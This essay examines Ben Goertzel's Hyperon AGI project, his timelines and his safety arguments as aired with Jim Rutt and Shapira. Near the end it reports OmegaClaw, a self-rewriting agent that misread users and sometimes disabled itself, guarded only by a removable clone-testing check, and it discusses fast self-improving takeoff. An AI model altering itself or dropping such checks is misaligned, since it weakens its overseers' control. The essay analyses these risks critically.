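In 2022 Rutt told Goertzel that a critic might call this a return to good old-fashioned AI, from the days when people thought programmers could write all the algorithms a machine would need. On this view, self-driving cars had shown that the world has too many peculiarities for that to work.

Goertzel replied that he had disliked the old approach so much that he took his doctorate in mathematics to avoid it. He divided it into three practices: writing knowledge as logic, ignoring uncertainty, and entering facts by hand instead of having the system learn them. OpenCog kept only the first. He said logic doesn't rule out learning, since a logical term can stand for a single pixel. He also said neural networks are as old-fashioned as anything in AI. They worked badly until there was enough data and computing power, and he expected most of the field's other old ideas to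 succeed eventually too.

This answers the criticism about facts better than it answers Rutt's criticism, which was about algorithms. People designed PLN, ECAN and MOSES, and the 2023 plan was to start with hand-written MeTTa and have learned code fill in the details. Potapov says one of Hyperon's two main challenges is that symbolic methods are brittle and depend on hand-made rules and representations.

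Rutt directed his complaint about evolution at the whole field, calling the subject his hobby horse, and Goertzel largely agreed. In 2023 Goertzel said that far too few people were using evolution to train neural networks, particularly networks with many internal loops, which the standard training method, backpropagation, handles badly. He mentioned InfoGAN, a type of network that learned facial features such as the width of a smile on its own but failed on more complex material. Nobody knew whether the design or the training method caused the failure, and he hadn't seen anyone try evolution to find out. He said he would fund a team to try it if he were a billionaire, but his own team was busy with Hyperon.

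Rutt pressed hardest on scale, having argued for years that the AtomSpace had to run on many machines. He recalled that he and Goertzel had once estimated that it would need about a thousand, or at least a number between 200 and 20,000. He asked whether the team had got it working on a thousand yet. Goertzel said they hadn't tried, but he believed it would work. The new version stored its Atoms in MongoDB and its indexes in Redis, both established databases, and he thought it should scale as well as they did. When Rutt asked about coordinating processes on distant machines, Goertzel said his colleagues had worked this out, but he hadn't fully studied how.

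The trial described in the paper was much smaller. André Senna, who leads this part of the project, had run the distributed AtomSpace on five servers with 300 million Atoms and some simple AI algorithms. He called the response times encouraging, but the component wasn't yet part of the MeTTa interpreter. Senna also explains that databases stay fast by predicting which data a program will need next and caching it. Their usual prediction methods work poorly on an AtomSpace because the next useful item may be anywhere in the graph.

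### The two other paths

Goertzel had not always presented Hyperon as the only option. His 2022 essay "Three Viable Paths to True AGI" described two others. One was to simulate a brain in far more biological detail than today's neural networks do. Goertzel thought the main thing missing was a way to record activity across large parts of a living brain. Rutt doubted that the hardware was suitable, because brains do everything in parallel and most computers essentially work one step at a time. Goertzel expected specialised chips within three to five years, and said there was plenty of research to do in the meantime.

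The other path, artificial chemistry, was why Rutt had invited Goertzel back. Small programs act on one another like molecules and produce new programs, in the hope that something intelligent will eventually emerge. Rutt had come up with the same idea several times and written toy versions. He wanted to evolve the chemistry itself, since natural evolution was limited to one. Goertzel proposed adding an AI observer that might watch 10,000 vats of these programs, pick out the 100 most promising, and refill the worst with variations on those 100. Rutt liked this very much but again thought the approach might need hardware that didn't exist. Goertzel conceded that nobody could yet calculate whether a clever observer would make up for slower machines. He was still betting on Hyperon, which could borrow from both of the other approaches.

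### What runs, and what it can do

In late 2023 there was little evidence of general ability. Goertzel had said a year earlier that his teams were using the older OpenCog to analyse genetic data from flies and humans and to help run humanoid robots such as Sophia. These were practical but narrow applications. One developer had used Hyperon itself to build a prototype that played the video game Pong. Goertzel and colleagues called the system "pre-alpha" and said it lacked many aspects of general intelligence that an ordinary one-year-old has.

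Goertzel said the team couldn't test the theory without scalable infrastructure. He compared Hyperon to the neural networks he taught in the 1990s, when training one with about 30 nodes took three hours. Their algorithms had been around for decades and needed only better hardware. He and Rutt returned to the subject in January 2024. According to The Jim Rutt Show, they discussed why scaling up requires a system to turn stated knowledge into procedures and back.

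Goertzel has kept working on Hyperon, and in a later interview with UX Magazine he named it as one of his main lines of work. Another of his recent projects, OmegaClaw, came up in his debate with Shapira as an example of alignment in practice, which means keeping an AI's goals in line with human ones. The example is relevant to the argument about safety but isn't evidence of whether Hyperon can generalise.

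Goertzel was right that a small AtomSpace couldn't settle the matter, because his method for learning which inferences to make needs a long record of past inferences, which a small system can't accumulate. But scale wasn't the only obstacle, and he acknowledged that solving it would just bring the team to the next set of problems. A thousand machines, each testing a million pairs of Atoms per second, would take about 17 months to try every pair in Senna's 300-million-Atom store once. Even with more hardware, Hyperon would need to choose premises well, and that part of the system was unfinished in 2023.

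The comparison with neural networks also leaves out the old ideas that still failed after computers got faster. A record of improving with size would distinguish Hyperon from those. The same system would have to do better on the same unfamiliar problems with 50 machines than with five, and better again with 500.

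## When AGI might come and how dangerous it would be

Goertzel expected AGI soon, even though Hyperon remained unproven and he thought LLMs couldn't reach AGI alone. In his 2026 debate with Shapira, he said the AI field already had the ideas that LLMs lack and mostly needed to combine them in the right way. He thought a scaled-up LLM and a hybrid would both fit his forecast, because both depended on computers approaching the power of a human brain.

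### Forecasts from 2007 to 2026

Around 2007, Goertzel gave several talks titled "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He told Shapira that the world hadn't tried. By 2019 his usual answer was 5 to 30 years. He has since given shorter ranges, for example in SuperDataScience's *The (Short) Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) and AI-Curious' *A Conversation with the AI Pioneer Who Coined ‘AGI’* (2025). The forecasts below are all for roughly human-level AGI, not superintelligence.

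| Date | Forecast | Period it covers | Where he gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 5 to 30 years | 2024 to 2049 | The Jim Rutt Show |
| July 2023 | 3 to 7 years | 2026 to 2030 | SuperDataScience |
| November 2023 | About 60% within five years | Up to November 2028 | The Jim Rutt Show |
| June 2025 | 1 to 3 years | June 2026 to June 2028 | AI-Curious |
| 2026 | About 2029, perhaps 2027 or 2032 | 2027 to 2032 | Shapira |

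In November 2023, Rutt recalled that Goertzel had given even odds of AGI within five years when they last chatted, and Goertzel raised the odds to about 60-40. Rutt was probably remembering a private conversation, since Goertzel gave no date or odds in his previous appearance on the show, in October 2022. It therefore isn't clear when those earlier five years began.

The 60% forecast has about two years left. If the chance of AGI had been the same every year, it would have been about 17% a year, and three years without AGI would leave about a 31% chance for the last two. Goertzel probably thought AGI was more likely in the later years, in which case his figure should have fallen by less. But it does seem to have fallen, because if 2029 is now his middle estimate, he must put the chance of AGI by November 2028 below half.

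Goertzel took the 2029 date from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolated the growth of computing power in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil calculated that by 2029 a desktop computer or server would roughly match a human brain, and assumed that software would catch up. His argument supports a forecast about hardware better than one about AGI, because faster computers let researchers try more ideas but don't determine when someone will find the right one. Goertzel told Shapira that running a dumb method on a bigger computer doesn't make the method smart.

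Other forecasters had moved towards Goertzel's date. According to Shapira, predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus had come down from about 2050 to about 2029, and the scenario *AI 2027* implied a takeoff, or rapid rise in AI's abilities, in about 2029 or 2031. Goertzel would expect a takeoff some months after human-level AGI, so the dates don't all describe the same event. Shapira also said that the Metaculus predictions had dropped in response to new GPT models. The agreement therefore supports Goertzel's timing more than his view of which design will lead to AGI.

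Rutt gave no date of his own in these conversations. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI*, he compared AI's progress to that of personal computers in the late 1970s and early 1980s, but said AI was moving ten times faster, and he expected the upheavals to get bigger. He also joked, in response to Goertzel's odds, that he had better spend all his money before AGI made it worthless.

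### Who would pay for AGI

In October 2022 Goertzel doubted that large technology companies would put much money into AGI. He argued in The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Viable Paths to True AGI* that these companies profited from systems that did well-understood work and improved a known measure, such as clicks on advertisements. He had seen the same preference while working with the US military, which wanted AI to obey doctrine rather than improvise. He thought an AGI would be imaginative and unpredictable, so he expected companies to favour AI that was easier to control.

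Investors also had little patience. Goertzel said sceptics now told him AGI was 20 or 30 years off and so not worth funding. He found this funny because people in his student days had thought it impossible or thousands of years away. Rutt blamed discount rates, the percentages by which investors mark down future money for each year they have to wait. At 10% a year, for example, a billion dollars in 25 years is worth about $92 million today.

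Goertzel hoped governments or volunteers might step in. He also thought one obvious breakthrough could convince everyone that AGI was coming and bring in government money and grassroots effort. ChatGPT came out six weeks later and had much that effect, but the companies he had doubted supplied much of the money. In November 2023, he told Rutt there was a genuine AGI race among big companies, although most of their resources still went to narrower work. In 2026, he said trillion-dollar companies were focusing on AGI.

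He was wrong about who would pay, but he kept part of his reasoning. He told Shapira that the leading companies weren't trying to give AI fundamental creativity, because they could automate much of the economy without it.

### Demons and mirrors

Rutt and Goertzel said very little about danger. The Jim Rutt Show divides the 2019 episode into six segments, none of them on risk. Near the end of the 2022 conversation, Goertzel mentioned that some people opposed funding AGI because they thought it would destroy the world. Rutt quoted the entrepreneur Elon Musk's phrase for this, "summoning the demon". Goertzel replied that the demon was already here and we could see it in the mirror. He thought that without a beneficial superhuman AGI, humanity had fairly high odds of causing mass destruction within a few decades, using methods that need no AGI. Rutt agreed that this was a separate topic, and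 they went back to funding.

Rutt attributed the warning to Musk and didn't say whether he shared it. He had discussed AI's risks on Clearer Thinking in June 2023 but didn't bring them up when Goertzel returned that November.

Shapira pursued the question Rutt had dropped and asked for a probability of doom. Goertzel offered π percent and said nobody had a rational way to estimate it. Shapira said the number matters because even a dangerous AGI might be worth the gamble if some other catastrophe were 80% likely by 2100, whereas if it were 10% likely, humanity could be more careful.

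A rough calculation supports Shapira. Suppose delaying AGI by five years exposes humanity to five more years of other dangers, such as nuclear war. If those dangers carry a 10% risk between now and 2100, spread evenly, the delay lowers the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If they carry a 50% risk over 30 years, which is one way to read "fairly high odds", it lowers the chance by about 11 points. A delay improves humanity's chances only if it reduces the risk from AGI by more than that. Goertzel's reply about the mirror therefore depends on estimates he declines to make.

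He also considered the people an earlier AGI might save. In 2010 he wrote that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns is killing his grandmother, since AGI could cure diseases. Shapira then proposed an imaginary dial that would make every group's breakthroughs arrive in half the time. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he expected his own system, which is still unproven, to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government anyway.

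### Spreading AI out and giving it a body

Goertzel's main safety proposal was to keep AGI out of the hands of a few owners. On The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, he summed up the main uses of AI as "selling, spying, killing and gambling" (by gambling he meant finance). Companies that succeed early with AI get more money and data, which they use to build better AI and pull further ahead. He blamed this process rather than bad people. If today's narrow systems were going to grow into an AGI, he wanted more of them to be teaching, curing diseases and making art.

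SingularityNET was Goertzel's attempt to change this. Programs on the network can trade with each other and with outside customers, and no central owner controls the exchange. His model was Linux, a free operating system that became hugely important without displacing Apple or Microsoft. According to TWIML AI's *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* (2023), he wanted AGI to spread in a similar way. Rutt liked the idea because he saw AI progress concentrating in fewer and fewer hands, but he said nobody knew whether the network would attract enough users.

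An open market doesn't by itself lead to better uses of AI, though. Goertzel was spinning off a company to bring customers to SingularityNET. It planned to start with financial firms, and one of its products was for managing risk. Goertzel himself gave risk management for large banks as an example of gambling. Decentralisation can give more people a say in what AI does, but they may still want to use it for selling and spying.

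In 2019 he also suggested giving an AGI a body. He thought a superhuman mind could in principle live on the internet, but he wasn't sure how well it would understand human values. People learn to distinguish themselves from the world by eating, feeling pain and handling objects. An AGI with a roughly human body might learn some of the same lessons and empathise with us more. Rutt said he hadn't thought of this benefit and liked the idea that people and AGIs would find each other more relatable. But an AGI could understand people without caring about them, as con artists do.

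The idea is also hard to reconcile with Hyperon. In 2023 Goertzel called Hyperon the least human-like of the main approaches to AGI and presented this as an advantage. He expected its path from human-level to superhuman ability to be very short because it can rewrite its own code. Rutt didn't ask whether that would be dangerous.

### Open code and a fast takeoff

In 2026 Goertzel told Shapira that a human-level AGI could make its software 10 to 100 times more efficient without any new hardware. He expected it to become significantly superhuman within 6 to 12 months, and far more so within another year or two. He thought it might take that long only because a sensible AGI would be cautious about altering itself.

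This makes open release harder to defend. If the code for a human-level AGI is public, its first developers may upgrade it carefully while someone else takes a copy and upgrades it as fast as possible. Open code could add many more competitors to the kind of race Goertzel feared between the United States and China, in which each country's AI would have to modify itself faster than the other's.

In 2023, Goertzel gave Rutt a reason to be comfortable with publishing Hyperon. Making a complex AI system work takes a lot of small practical knowledge, which even Google's experts would need time to acquire, so his team might keep its lead for a while. But in the same conversation, he guessed that Anthropic had caught up quickly because its founders brought such knowledge from OpenAI. And once a human-level AGI existed, anyone running a copy could ask it for help.

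Shapira couldn't see how giving everyone a superhumanly powerful AI would produce a stable balance. Goertzel agreed that the months between human-level AGI and superintelligence would be the most dangerous, because people would try to use these systems for their own ends. But he thought the realistic options were for many groups around the world to have AGI or for Trump, Xi and Putin to each control one. He would have liked a benevolent, democratic world government to set the pace, but he didn't expect one in the next few years.

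This is a serious argument against concentration, but it doesn't show that wide release is safer. One bad decision could affect everyone if there were only three owners. Thousands of owners might each have less power, but more people could make such a decision, and an agreement among a few of them would no longer be enough to make everyone stop. Which is worse depends on whether the careful groups could contain a reckless one, and Goertzel didn't explain how they would do that in the months he feared most.

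He was more hopeful about what would follow. He expected superintelligences to form a "mindplex", something more unified than a society but less so than a single mind. They could share parts of their minds directly, and he argued that agents who cooperate and share ideas can solve more hard problems than agents who hide things from each other. The Jim Rutt Show's *Worldviews* lists a similar argument among the topics of his January 2026 conversation with Rutt.

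Shapira objected that all these agents would share one world, so one agent's success could mean another's failure. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe, saying a superintelligence wouldn't see itself as playing a game. He accepted that AI would become much better at achieving goals, but compared this to his ability to beat his five-year-old daughter at freeze tag, which he said isn't what his life is about. That doesn't answer the objection, because an AI could harm people without regarding them as opponents. The efficiency argument has a similar gap, since superintelligences might cooperate very well with each other and still leave humans out.

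### Would a kind AGI stay kind?

Goertzel answered that the individual AIs would care about people if their builders designed and raised them to. Shapira raised the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a mind of any intelligence could have any goals. Goertzel called it dishonest and misleading, although he allowed that it might be true in principle. He thought what mattered was which minds people would actually build, and he compared building them to bringing up children. Shapira replied that it's hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it is innate, and said an AI's designers would have to build in the equivalent.

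Goertzel had also tried to work out mathematically whether good goals would survive as an AGI rewrote itself. He concluded that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate, partly because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't prove this for an AGI barely at human level, which would find it harder to model itself, and he considers that period the most dangerous. He also couldn't show that an AGI with bad values would grow out of them.

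His team was already seeing small failures of this kind in OmegaClaw, an experimental agent that combines an LLM with Hyperon's symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code during a conversation. It sometimes misunderstood what a user wanted and occasionally disabled itself. Goertzel didn't think it was smart enough to be dangerous, and the team hadn't yet added the goal system meant to make it compassionate. After these failures, the team had OmegaClaw test each change on a clone before altering itself. The code is on GitHub, so anyone who runs a copy can remove that precaution.
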